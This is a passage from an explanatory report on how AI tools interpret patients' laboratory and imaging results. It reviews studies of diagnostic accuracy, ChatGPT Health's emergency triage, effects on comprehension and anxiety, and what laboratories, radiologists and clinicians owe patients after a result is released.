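In KFF's poll, 65% of the people who had entered medical information into an AI tool were concerned about the privacy of that information. Liz Salmi advises patients to remove their name and Social Security number first. Removing them limits the harm if a single chat leaks, although the company can still link the result to the patient's account. This precaution helps less with genetic results, which, as Riconda notes, raise privacy questions for the patient's family too.

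## Where AI explanations go wrong and how they judge urgency

In two evaluations published in 2026, leading AI models identified the right diagnosis from test results and a short medical history in 82 to 93% of cases. They did worse without the doctor's first impression of the case, and they seemed to leave many findings out of long check-up reports. It is less clear how well they judge urgency. In the best-known test, ChatGPT Health sent patients to an emergency department in fewer than half of simulated emergencies. But that figure comes from just two medical conditions, and later models mostly did better on the same cases.

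### Five steps at which an explanation can fail

To explain a result, an AI interpreter has to read the value, compare it with the right range, consider the patient's circumstances, cover the findings that matter and give sensible advice.

An AI can misread a laboratory report that has lost its format. These reports keep the test, value, unit and range in separate columns, and text that a patient copies into a chat can lose that layout. In *Checkup2Action*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 the same check-up reports as plain extracted text and as full page images with their tables intact. The share of physician-listed problems that the model found was 8 percentage points lower with plain text. Restoring the table structure recovered about half of that loss.

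Models can also be wrong about where a number came from. Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, tested the three models on blood counts. GPT-5 mistook plasma cell percentages from a manual count for the analyzer's output. Confusing units could do more harm, though documented cases seem to be scarce. A glucose of 18 is far too high in mmol/L, which British laboratories use, but dangerously low in mg/dL, the usual American unit.

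If a patient types in a value without its reference range, the model has to supply one from memory. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete, did this inconsistently. Ye and colleagues used blood counts that came with ranges, and they recorded only one range error, in which DeepSeek R1 misinterpreted the limits. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, an October 2026 review, still lists inaccurate reference information among the risks of language models.

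Missing history had a larger effect. Ye and colleagues first gave each model the clinician's initial suspicion along with the patient's symptoms, examination and blood count. When they removed only the suspicion, GPT-5's share of correct diagnoses fell from 93% to 79%. Some of the higher scores may have come from repeating the clinician's guess. Grok 4 agreed with the initial suspicion in 96 of 100 cases, but with the final diagnosis in only 89. A patient who pastes in only a blood count gives the model less information than either version of this test did.

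AI explanations also contain fabrications. GPT-5 made 12 factual errors about the analyzer's warnings, including instructions for the laboratory to correct white-cell counts by hand, a correction modern analyzers make automatically. Omissions probably matter more to patients. One clinician who used Stanford's drafting tool complained that it skipped values, and Xiang and colleagues measured omissions directly, as described below.

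Sometimes the explanation is sound but the advice is wrong, and a patient has little chance of noticing. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) described a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was thirsty and mildly nauseated. The patient's glucose was 320 mg/dL, the blood was slightly acidic and ketones were high. ChatGPT Health recognized early diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acid that doctors treat as an emergency. Yet in 5 of 16 responses it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. One of those responses called the patient's normal potassium and creatinine "reassuring".

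### Accuracy on laboratory results and check-up reports

In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026) tested newer models on cases from a textbook for medical students and junior doctors. The table compares their evaluation with the two evaluations on blood counts and check-up reports.

| Evaluation | Models | Cases | Graders | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 | 100 real blood counts | Four laboratory physicians | Correct diagnosis in 93%, 89% and 92%; without the clinician's suspicion, 79%, 72% and 77% |
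| Ulutaş and Pekmezci | ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 textbook cases | Two specialists | Correct diagnosis in 88%, 84% and 82%; clearly unsafe advice in 2%, 4% and 5% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro | Real check-up reports, from a set of 2,000 | Software; three physicians for 500 reports | Found 25 to 60% of the problems physicians had listed; physicians judged 84% of outputs fully reasonable |

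The first two evaluations asked for answers suited to clinicians. Ye and colleagues told each model to act as a laboratory expert and banned disclaimers, so the results don't show how the same models would explain a blood count to a worried patient. They also excluded patients whose counts were normal or only subtly abnormal, although most results on a portal are like that. The study therefore can't show how often a model would alarm a healthy person over a single flagged value. This could happen, because all three models sometimes inferred a disease from one abnormal value.

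The textbook cases have a different weakness because the models may have seen the book in training. The rates of unsafe advice are also imprecise. Two unsafe answers in 100 are compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 7%. The graders flagged only clear-cut dangers.

The study by Xiang and colleagues comes closest to what patients need. Each model turned check-up reports, which averaged 13 pages, into cards that each named a problem, its priority, the department to visit and how soon to go. Physicians had listed about six problems per report. GPT-5.1 found 53% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 60% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 25%, though Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely raised a problem that wasn't on the physicians' list.

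These figures probably exaggerate the omissions, because software matched cards to the listed problems by comparing their wording, and the instructions forbade the models to name diagnoses, while the physicians' summaries often named them. Without that ban, GPT-5.1 matched 83% of the problems but also began to overstate findings. For a patient with a lung nodule, a mildly raised tumor marker and a family history, one unrestricted version described "highly suspicious early-stage lung cancer", while the restricted version called the evidence insufficient for a diagnosis and recommended follow-up imaging.

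The physicians' verdict was more favorable, with 84% of outputs rated fully reasonable, 13% slightly wrong in timing and 3% less appropriate. They considered the priority, department, timing and safety of the advice but didn't separately score missing findings, so a short list of sensible cards could rate well despite omissions. Only 1.9% of the listed problems were high-priority, so the study provides little evidence about emergencies.

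Most of these models already have successors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians who compared answers to health questions rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of older models and other physicians, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. In OpenAI's monitoring, the share of health responses with a possible factual error fell 71% over two months. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and the figures cover health questions of every kind, so the error rate for test results is still unknown.

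### How ChatGPT Health judged urgency

Ramaswamy and colleagues, at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health on 9–11 January 2026, within days of its launch. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added laboratory values, vital signs or examination findings. They collected 960 responses by testing each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care.

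Three physicians used published guidelines to decide how urgent each case was. They assigned a single correct answer to half of the vignettes and accepted two neighboring answers for the rest. The main results come from the 480 responses to vignettes with a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct overall | Correct with test data | Correct without test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
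| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 43.8% | 53.1% |

ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). All 64 concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. The chatbot also advised more urgent care than needed for 65% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home. In a later test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it recommended emergency care in all 128 responses.

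When someone played down the symptoms, the chatbot's advice showed no clear change in cases with one right answer. In borderline cases, the share of responses that departed from its usual advice rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all such changes were toward less urgent care.

### Criticism and tests of later models

The journal's reviewers raised several objections in the published peer review file. One pointed out that there were only four emergency vignettes and that varying the patient's race or circumstances barely changed most answers, so the 960 responses were a much smaller test than they appeared to be. The prompts also didn't resemble patients' messages. They told the chatbot to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. In their reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted these limits but argued that real messages would be less complete and organized,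 so the chatbot was unlikely to do better with them.

OpenAI made a similar objection. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, not a verdict from one prompt, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. According to Pulse, OpenAI also said that it continually updates the model. All US adults have since gained access, so the results for newer models matter more.

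*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompts, the models under-triaged the patient in 17% of their responses to emergencies. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models received the same rewritten messages but had to answer by choosing a letter.

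The next table shows how many of 12 responses advised going straight to an emergency department. Two AI graders classified the free-text answers, and the ranges show where they disagreed.

| Case | Original prompt, forced letter | Patient's words, free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory values | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3–6 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7–8 |
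| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 |

Every free answer that fell short still told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two, and often the same day. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if ketones were high. A physician on the research team thought this was reasonable for a first reply and doubted that the asthma case needed emergency care. That is one person's judgment against three others', but the 52% depends heavily on this single disputed case. The retest is more reassuring about ketoacidosis with laboratory values, because all six models recommended the emergency department every time in every format.

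In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) are more critical of conditional answers, arguing that a reply that mixes home care, emergency warnings and questions leaves a patient unsure what to do first. They described symptoms to 11 models in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses held off to ask for it, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and graded the answers, so these results also depend partly on an AI model's judgment.

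### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A model can estimate a patient's risk correctly and still give bad advice if its threshold for recommending emergency care is too high. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models separately for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation.

If a missed emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary trip, a model should recommend emergency care whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 / (1 + *R*). That cutoff is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and about 9% if a miss is ten times as bad.

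Yamin and colleagues used the cases from the Mount Sinai study and found that the models were very good at ranking them by risk. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, the models would assign the emergency a higher probability 95 to 99% of the time. They included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health in January. Telling GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no more unnecessary referrals. Much of the under-triage therefore seems to come from how the model weighed these two errors rather than from poor diagnosis. The weighting doesn't explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict.

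Without any such instruction, the later models that Yamin and colleagues highlighted, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, caught 94 to 100% of emergencies. They also recommended an emergency department for 12 to 28% of the other cases, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health. The emergency scores all come from the same four vignettes, so the high scores are based on as few cases as the low one.

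If 100 of every 100,000 results that patients ask about needed emergency care, a model that caught 97% of emergencies and had a 20% false-alarm rate would miss three emergencies and send 19,980 other people to hospital unnecessarily. The real number of false alarms would probably be much lower, since most portal results look less worrying than these vignettes, but even a 1% rate would mean about ten unnecessary trips for each emergency caught.

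### What these cases show about test results

The Mount Sinai study focuses on symptoms, but it is also relevant to portal results. In the prompts that included data, the user told ChatGPT Health that the results had "just posted to my patient portal" and asked what they meant and how urgently to act. Including the data cut over-triage from 95% to 34% in cases that patients could monitor at home, so the headline figure of 65% is probably too high for patients who supply their results.

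Test data didn't help the chatbot judge emergencies. It under-triaged 56% of them with test data and 47% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. But all five ketoacidosis errors came from the version that included laboratory values, not the one with symptoms alone. In their replies to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have put too much weight on normal values.

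Two scenarios are more like an ordinary portal result. ChatGPT Health correctly advised seeing a doctor within weeks in 31 of 32 responses about mildly raised liver enzymes in someone without symptoms. It gave the same correct advice in 25 of 32 responses about a low platelet count on routine tests, but the other seven told the patient to monitor the problem at home.

None of these studies tests the most common situation, in which a patient with no symptoms pastes in a panel with one or two flagged results. They also include few results that are dangerous on their own. One Mount Sinai scenario involved high potassium in a patient with kidney disease and leg cramps, but the physicians accepted either emergency care or a visit within 24 to 48 hours. Across the 12 scenarios where they accepted either answer, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care in only 2 of 384 responses. This doesn't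 show whether it would tell someone with very high potassium to go to hospital the same day.

### A potassium of 6.8 in a patient who feels well

A portal might show a potassium of 6.8 mmol/L for a patient with no symptoms. Doctors commonly treat 6.5 or more as severe because of the danger to the heart. As with a 5.3, the cause may be kidney disease, a common drug, or red cells bursting in the sample (hemolysis). Red cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so hemolysis can produce a high reading even when the patient's potassium is normal.

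Dangerously high potassium often causes no symptoms, so a patient who feels well may still be in danger. Laboratories usually check for hemolysis and note it on the report if they find it. Hemolysis makes a falsely high reading more likely, but a patient with failing kidneys can have both a hemolyzed sample and high potassium. Even if the report doesn't mention hemolysis, the reading may be falsely high, because repeatedly clenching the fist during the blood draw can also raise it. The patient needs a fresh sample and an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The ECG can reveal immediate danger, but a normal one doesn't rule it out.

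The cutoff described above shows why the patient shouldn't wait. Even if a model thought there was a 70% chance that the sample was damaged, the remaining 30% chance of a real emergency would be more than three times the 9% cutoff. A safe explanation might read:

> Your potassium is 6.8 mmol/L, well above the usual upper limit of about 5.1. A true level this high can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, even if you feel fine. The number can also be falsely high if blood cells broke in the tube, but only a new test can show that. Go to an emergency department now for a repeat blood test and an ECG, and have someone else drive. Call 911 if you feel faint, very weak or short of breath, or have chest pain or an irregular heartbeat. Take this result and a list of your medications with you.

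The explanation should put the advice first and the questions after it, so that the patient doesn't wait to finish the conversation before leaving. The useful questions are:

- When was the blood draw, and has anyone repeated the test since?
- Does the report mention hemolysis or a problem with the sample?
- Do you have kidney disease, diabetes or heart failure?
- Which medications do you take, including potassium supplements and salt substitutes?
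- What were your earlier potassium results?
- Has the laboratory or your doctor already contacted you about this?

A normal repeat test would change the advice, and instructions from a doctor who has already seen the result might too. The other answers mainly help the emergency staff. A history of normal results and a comment about hemolysis would make a false reading more likely, but not likely enough to justify waiting until Monday.

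The same questions would matter much more for the woman with a potassium of 5.3. Someone who has healthy kidneys, takes no relevant drugs and has a comment about hemolysis on the report may need only a routine repeat test, whereas someone who has just started a drug that raises potassium should call the clinic sooner. Sending everyone with a 5.3 to an emergency department would be over-triage.

Early versions of ChatGPT often failed to account for what might have happened to a sample before analysis, according to *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine*. A model that does account for hemolysis can give it too much weight. It might correctly say that a damaged sample is a common cause of a high potassium reading, then suggest asking the doctor for a repeat test this week. If the patient's potassium really is 6.8 mmol/L, they could die before the appointment.

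### False reassurance and delayed care

The claim in news reports that ChatGPT Health "missed half of medical emergencies" is based on 33 simulated responses in the Mount Sinai study. No patients took part, though the reports can give the impression that patients were harmed. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), says that the tool under-triaged more than half of the emergency cases but does not mention that these cases covered only two conditions.

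Published accounts of real patients who delayed care because an AI interpreter misjudged a test result are hard to find. This is weak evidence that such delays don't happen, because consumer chats stay outside the medical record and a doctor who treats someone two days late may never ask what a chatbot told them. Researchers could look for cases by asking patients who arrive late with a seriously abnormal result whether they had consulted a chatbot, and by reading the conversation if the patient still has it.

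It would also be hard to tell what difference the chatbot had made, because many people wait too long without AI, as most of the kidney transplant patients did in the study of mock results described earlier. An AI interpreter that caught half of these mistakes would be better than reading the portal alone, but it could still harm a patient who would otherwise have called the clinic.

*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an AAFP commentary for family physicians, lists summarizing test results as a low-stakes use of chatbots. Summarizing is low-stakes for most results, but a patient who can't interpret a potassium value doesn't know beforehand whether a question about it is low-stakes. An AI interpreter therefore has to check every result for urgency, even if the patient asks only for a summary.

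## What AI explanations do to understanding and worry

Readers nearly always rate AI-simplified reports as clearer than the originals, but it is less certain that they understand much more or worry less. In a randomized trial with 803 people, an AI version of a brain scan report raised comprehension scores slightly and left anxiety unchanged. A larger survey found less anxiety, but everyone in it read the AI version second. No published trial seems to have followed patients who used AI on their own results without supervision and recorded what they did next.

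### One brain scan report, two groups

Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Half read a radiologist's report of a brain MRI, and the other half read what ChatGPT 5.2 wrote when asked to explain that report in simple terms. Everyone then took a quiz on the report and answered three questions about how worried it had made them.

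The AI group averaged 5.78 out of 7 and the other group 5.61, a gain of about one correct answer for every six readers. Cohen's *d*, which compares the difference between groups with the spread between individuals, was about 0.12, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. The researchers' rank-based test gave p = 0.007, but their reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.36 points, so the gain may be close to zero.

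Average anxiety was 3.23 out of 5 with the original and 3.24 with the AI version. The same calculation gives an interval of about −0.11 to 0.13 for the difference, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely, at least for this text and these readers. People who read the original already got 80% of the quiz right, so there was little confusion for the AI to clear up.

Alarifi and colleagues put more weight on the finding that people who scored higher on the quiz reported more anxiety (r = 0.182), as did people with higher health literacy (r = 0.283). They call this the "paradox of clarity" and suggest that jargon may protect some patients by letting them stay optimistic.

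The correlation only weakly supports that idea. Quiz scores account for only about 3% of the variation in anxiety (0.182² ≈ 0.03). Careful readers may also both score better and take an imaginary scan more seriously, while people who rush through the survey do neither. Some participants probably did rush, since more than four in five had a degree but nearly three quarters scored below "adequate" on a standard test of health literacy.

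The randomized comparison can't show whether better understanding raises anxiety, because simplification improved understanding so little. Even if the correlation between the two were entirely causal, a gain of 0.17 points on the quiz would raise anxiety by only about 0.02 points, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

### Three lung scans, each read twice

Juan Serna, Jae Ho Sohn and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, surveyed 1,815 volunteers from the research platform Prolific in July 2025. According to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, each volunteer read three lung cancer screening reports. One was negative, one was negative for cancer but described complicated incidental findings, and one was highly suspicious for cancer. After reading each original report, participants answered questions, read a ChatGPT version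 that a radiologist had checked, and answered questions again.

Participants understood more and felt less anxious with AI summaries of all three lung screening reports, including the suspicious one, according to HealthManagement's *AI summaries clarify lung screening results*. The clearest gain was in knowing what should happen next, which many had struggled to identify from the more complex originals. Comprehension improved most among people who rated their own English literacy as low, and they also reported a larger fall in anxiety.

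After reading the AI version, more people said they would wait for a scheduled appointment instead of trying to reach their clinician the same day. The shift was largest for the complicated but cancer-free scan and smaller for the suspicious one, which is roughly what a doctor would hope for. However, people don't always do what they say they would about an imaginary scan. At Vanderbilt, educational text beside real results barely changed how often patients sent messages. Some of Serna's participants still got the next step wrong after reading the summary.

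### Why the two studies disagree about anxiety

The order of reading is probably part of the explanation. Serna's participants had already read the report's most alarming phrases and had some time to absorb them before they saw the AI version. Any second explanation, or even rereading the original, might have calmed them. They also answered the same questions about both versions, and the AI version was visibly simpler, so they could guess that the researchers expected it to be less frightening. Alarifi's participants saw only one version.

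People seem to find AI text clearer whichever version they read first. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, a December 2025 study, 61 patients read an original report and an AI summary in random order. They rated the summary as considerably easier to read and understand, even after the researchers adjusted for order. It isn't clear whether the fall in anxiety would also remain after that adjustment.

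The reports differed too. One of Serna's was a negative scan, which is good news when explained plainly. His participants also had more confusion to clear up, especially about the next step. But that can't explain everything, because anxiety also fell for the suspicious scan, where plainer wording makes bad news easier to recognize. Perhaps knowing what happens next is calming in itself, or perhaps the order of reading accounted for most of the drop.

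A study of real patients has the same weakness. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured anxiety in 100 patients at a heart hospital in Xiamen, China. All had previously been hospitalized with a heart attack or heart failure and were having another echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart). Their anxiety rose after they received the conventional report and fell after they read an AI explanation that a clinician had reviewed. The explanation also compared the new scan with an earlier one, so patients could see whether their heart had improved.

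These patients were reading about their own hearts, so their worry was more realistic than an online volunteer's. But they always read the AI explanation after the conventional report, and Sun and colleagues say their design can't show that the explanation caused the fall in anxiety. They considered a control group impractical because withholding the conventional report would be unethical. They could still have given everyone the conventional report and made half the patients wait an hour for the AI explanation. Comparing the two groups just before the waiting group received it would have shown how much anxiety fades without it.

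A fall in anxiety is also not always a good outcome. An accurate explanation should leave a patient with a potassium of 6.8 worried enough to go to an emergency department. An AI interpreter that falsely reassured this patient would score well on the scales these studies used. A better test would check whether worry falls after harmless results and whether people still act on dangerous ones.

### Finding a report clear and understanding it

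The most impressive results come from studies that asked people how clear a report seemed. For *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 adults from a radiology waiting area in Kiel, Germany. Each read one version of a fictitious MRI report describing a probable meningioma, a usually benign tumor of the brain's lining. GPT-4o wrote the simplified version and two radiologists reviewed it, but the participants didn't know that GPT-4o had written it.

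| Average rating, out of 5 | Original report | AI version | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 2.17 | 4.00 | 1.79 |
| Tone and trust | 2.83 | 4.03 | 1.31 |
| Usability | 2.49 | 4.05 | 1.46 |
| Overall impression | 2.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 |

The effect on clarity is about 15 times the effect on Alarifi's quiz. The Kiel participants may have had more to gain than Alarifi's, since only 22% had a university degree. But Horr and colleagues didn't test comprehension, and laypeople are likely to prefer a text written for them to one written for doctors.

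Most earlier research also relied on ratings. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies published between 2022 and 2025. Patients and other laypeople rated their understanding at 2.16 out of 5 for original reports and 4.04 for AI versions. The reviewers caution that these ratings may not match what people actually understood. The studies were also small, with a median of 17 lay readers in those that included them.

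Ratings can be high even when a summary is wrong. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues pooled, 7.2% of AI versions contained some error and 0.9% contained a clinically significant one, although the second figure comes from only two studies. A patient who can't follow the original has no easy way to notice either kind of error.

A pilot study at UCHealth, a Colorado health system, shows the problem on a small scale. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (2025), four patient volunteers each read 30 reports and ChatGPT's summaries of them. They felt confident that they understood the original in 26% of responses and the summary in 98%. Radiologists thought about 85% of the summaries captured the originals well, according to UCHealth's *Can AI translations of medical test results reduce confusion and anxiety* (2025). One of the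 remaining summaries described the vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, as "a smaller artery in your neck".

Justin Honce, the neuroradiologist who led the pilot, told UCHealth that a small but significant group of patients understood less after reading the AI summary. Because the pilot had four volunteers, he was probably describing particular responses rather than a distinct group of people. Still, average scores can look good even when a summary confuses some readers.

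The largest trial with patients' own reports took place in Munich, where Philipp Prucker and colleagues studied 200 people with cancer who had just had a follow-up CT scan. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025), the researchers assigned patients alternately to a standard report or a version written by Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. The median reading time was seven minutes for the standard report and two for the AI version. Patients who got the AI version had 13 times the odds of rating their comprehension higher.

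Patients in the trial could know which version they had, which may have influenced their ratings. Assignment also alternated between the groups, so staff could predict which one the next patient would join. Radiologists checked all the AI versions and found factual errors in 6% and omissions in 7%. Without that check, a patient who found the two-minute version clear would have had little reason to read the seven-minute one and discover what was missing.

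### What patients and doctors prefer

*Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (Magni, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten mammogram and ultrasound reports, ranging from normal to highly suspicious, with versions that GPT-4 had cut to about 50 words each in February 2024. Readers at two breast imaging centers in Milan saw the versions in random order and weren't told which was which. In 2,965 evaluations by 314 people, mostly women attending for breast imaging, they preferred the AI version 63.3% of the time. This preference varied little with the seriousness of the findings, from 62.4% for the most suspicious reports to 64.8% for normal ones.

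Twenty physicians, half of them breast radiologists, preferred the radiologist's version for themselves in 74.0% of their evaluations, but chose the AI version as better for patients 81.0% of the time. Their own preference differed from that of patients, who have less use for technical detail. The physicians knew which version was which, so their attitudes toward AI may have affected both answers.

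The physicians considered the AI text potentially misleading in 10.5% of evaluations. Patients could not have made that judgment, so their preference for the AI text is weak evidence of whether it was safe. They also preferred the radiologist's version in more than a third of evaluations, and those aged 25 to 30 preferred it in most of theirs.

### Patients on their own

The table shows how much the main studies differ from the situation of a patient who pastes a new result into a chatbot at home.

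| Study | Readers' own results? | Did a clinician check the AI text? | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarifi and colleagues | No | No check described | Quiz, anxiety |
| Serna and colleagues | No | Yes | Comprehension, anxiety, intention to wait |
| Horr and colleagues | No | Yes | Ratings |
| Magni and colleagues | No | Physicians rated it | Ratings, preference |
| Prucker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Ratings, reading time |
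| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Ratings, anxiety |

None of these studies tested a conversation, in which a patient can ask for reassurance or leave out an important fact. The usability study of a portal chatbot at UC San Diego came closer, because patients chose any of their own past results and typed their own questions. But *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* reports that, after some initial checks, nobody logged the answers or systematically reviewed them for errors. The patients' satisfaction therefore can't show whether they got good explanations.

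One of those patients had several colon polyps and asked how worried to be about them. The researchers point out that the benign tissue finding was reassuring but that the size of one polyp still called for continued surveillance. A patient who remembers only that the tissue was benign will feel better and may skip the next colonoscopy. A questionnaire completed the same day would record the relief but not the skipped colonoscopy.

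Trials also give everyone the explanation, whereas patients using a portal have to open it. From January 2024 to November 2025, two institutions offered families plain-language versions of children's imaging reports, automatically generated by Scanslated's software. About half of families viewed the standard report, but only 9% viewed the plain-language one, according to AuntMinnie's *Patient-friendly radiology reports improve family comprehension*. AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports* describes an earlier trial with 99 patients, in which those who received a Scanslated report had about three times the odds of reporting better understanding. Even if that benefit is real, the many families who never open the plain-language report don't get it.

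### Studies under way

In June 2025 UCHealth described a follow-up to its pilot. The researchers, who include Liz Salmi, planned to recruit patients at the University of Colorado Cancer Center to review AI summaries alongside radiologists and oncologists. The study includes both specialties because they may notice different problems. For example, Honce says growing cancer and damage from treatment can look very similar on a scan. An oncologist who knows the patient's treatment history might want to qualify a summary that a radiologist would accept. The study should help show which summaries need correcting, though patients won't be reading them alone.

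In another registered trial, researchers plan to give 200 patients short videos in which an AI avatar explains their radiology reports. Medical staff will review every video first, according to Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations. Veeva's *Multimodal radiology report to improve patient centered radiology* shows that all the patients will get a video and then complete a survey, so there will be no control group.

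Researchers at Emory University tested GPT-5 summaries, clickable definitions and videos with 100 patients. The median comprehension rating rose from 4 to 5 out of 5, according to RT Medical, a radiology vendor. Radiologists edited the summaries beforehand, removing an average of about 25 words from each and adding almost none. Only 54% of patients said they would be somewhat or very comfortable with summaries that no physician had edited.

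Neither the UCHealth plan nor the video trial appears designed to count messages, visits or delayed diagnoses. A trial that did would have to be much larger. Suppose 2% of patients with an abnormal result miss a follow-up they need, and an AI interpreter raises this to 3%. Researchers would need about 3,800 patients with abnormal results in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A single large health system could recruit that many, since Vanderbilt's study of educational text was far larger.

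## What responsibilities an AI interpreter takes on

Once a test result is ready, laboratories, radiologists and ordering clinicians have duties, many of them to one another rather than to the patient. No one has a clear duty to explain the result in the hours between its release and the clinician's first contact with the patient. A company or hospital that offers an AI interpreter for those hours takes on some responsibility for what the patient does next, though much of it is moral rather than legal. Medical bodies, laboratories and developers mostly accept that such a tool may explain terms, but they disagree about what else it should do and who should check its answers.

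### What laboratories, radiologists and clinicians already owe

US laboratories work under CLIA, federal rules named after the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. A laboratory needs systems that report results accurately and reliably. According to the CDC's *Addendum S*, its order form must also ask, where applicable, for a contact who can receive a life-threatening result. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the laboratory to immediately alert whoever requested a test if it produces a critical value. It also requires a laboratory that finds a mistake in a report to promptly notify the person who ordered the test and issue a correction. None of these provisions requires the laboratory to call the patient.

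Suppose a potassium of 6.8 becomes final at eight on a Friday evening. The laboratory meets CLIA's requirements by phoning the on-call doctor and recording the time and the doctor's name. The doctor then calls the patient, who may not answer an unknown number but may already have seen the result on the portal. Neither the laboratory nor the doctor would call about a potassium of 5.3.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, asks radiologists to speed up communication when a finding needs urgent treatment, when a new reading contradicts an earlier one in a way that could harm the patient, or when a significant, unexpected finding could get worse if nobody acts on it. Radiologists should usually contact the referring clinician, who shares responsibility for obtaining the result and acting on it. If they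 can't reach the clinician quickly, telling the patient directly "may be appropriate". The College says the document is educational and doesn't set a legal standard of care.

Under the American Medical Association's *Reporting clinical test results*, part of its ethics code, physicians should make sure that patients know when to expect a result and what to do if it doesn't arrive. Patients should also get the result in a form they can understand. If a third party gives it to them directly, the ordering physician should know beforehand and have access to the result as the patient will see it. Immediate release makes this hard, and an AI explanation on a laboratory's portal makes it harder because the physician may never see what the patient read.

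### Between release and first contact

These duties cover delivering the result and the clinician's eventual decision, but they leave out much of what the woman with a potassium of 5.3 wants to know on Friday night. Nobody has to tell her what the H means, whether the result can wait until Monday, or when her doctor will look at it. Nobody has to notice if she decides that her kidneys are failing, or that she must be fine because no one has called.

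Participants in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, a 2026 qualitative study, gave chatbots screenshots of their reports before a professional had explained them.

It isn't clear how far a laboratory's responsibility extends once software interprets its results. In discussions included in a CDC report (2024), federal advisers found it difficult to say where CLIA should stop applying when interpretation happens outside the laboratory. They were discussing software that helps produce results, such as programs that analyze genetic data, rather than software that explains results to patients.

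The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) wants federal authorities to set out what each party must do. But the ADLM's *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, published in February 2026, excludes generative AI, which most AI interpreters use. The ADLM's July 2026 policy brief, *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, warns that hospitals often split responsibility for AI among IT departments, researchers and vendors. This can leave nobody clearly in charge of investigating a failure.

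### Eight candidate duties

A "duty" of an AI interpreter is shorthand for something its developer and its deployer (the hospital, laboratory or company that offers it to patients) should make sure it does, because software can't owe a patient anything.

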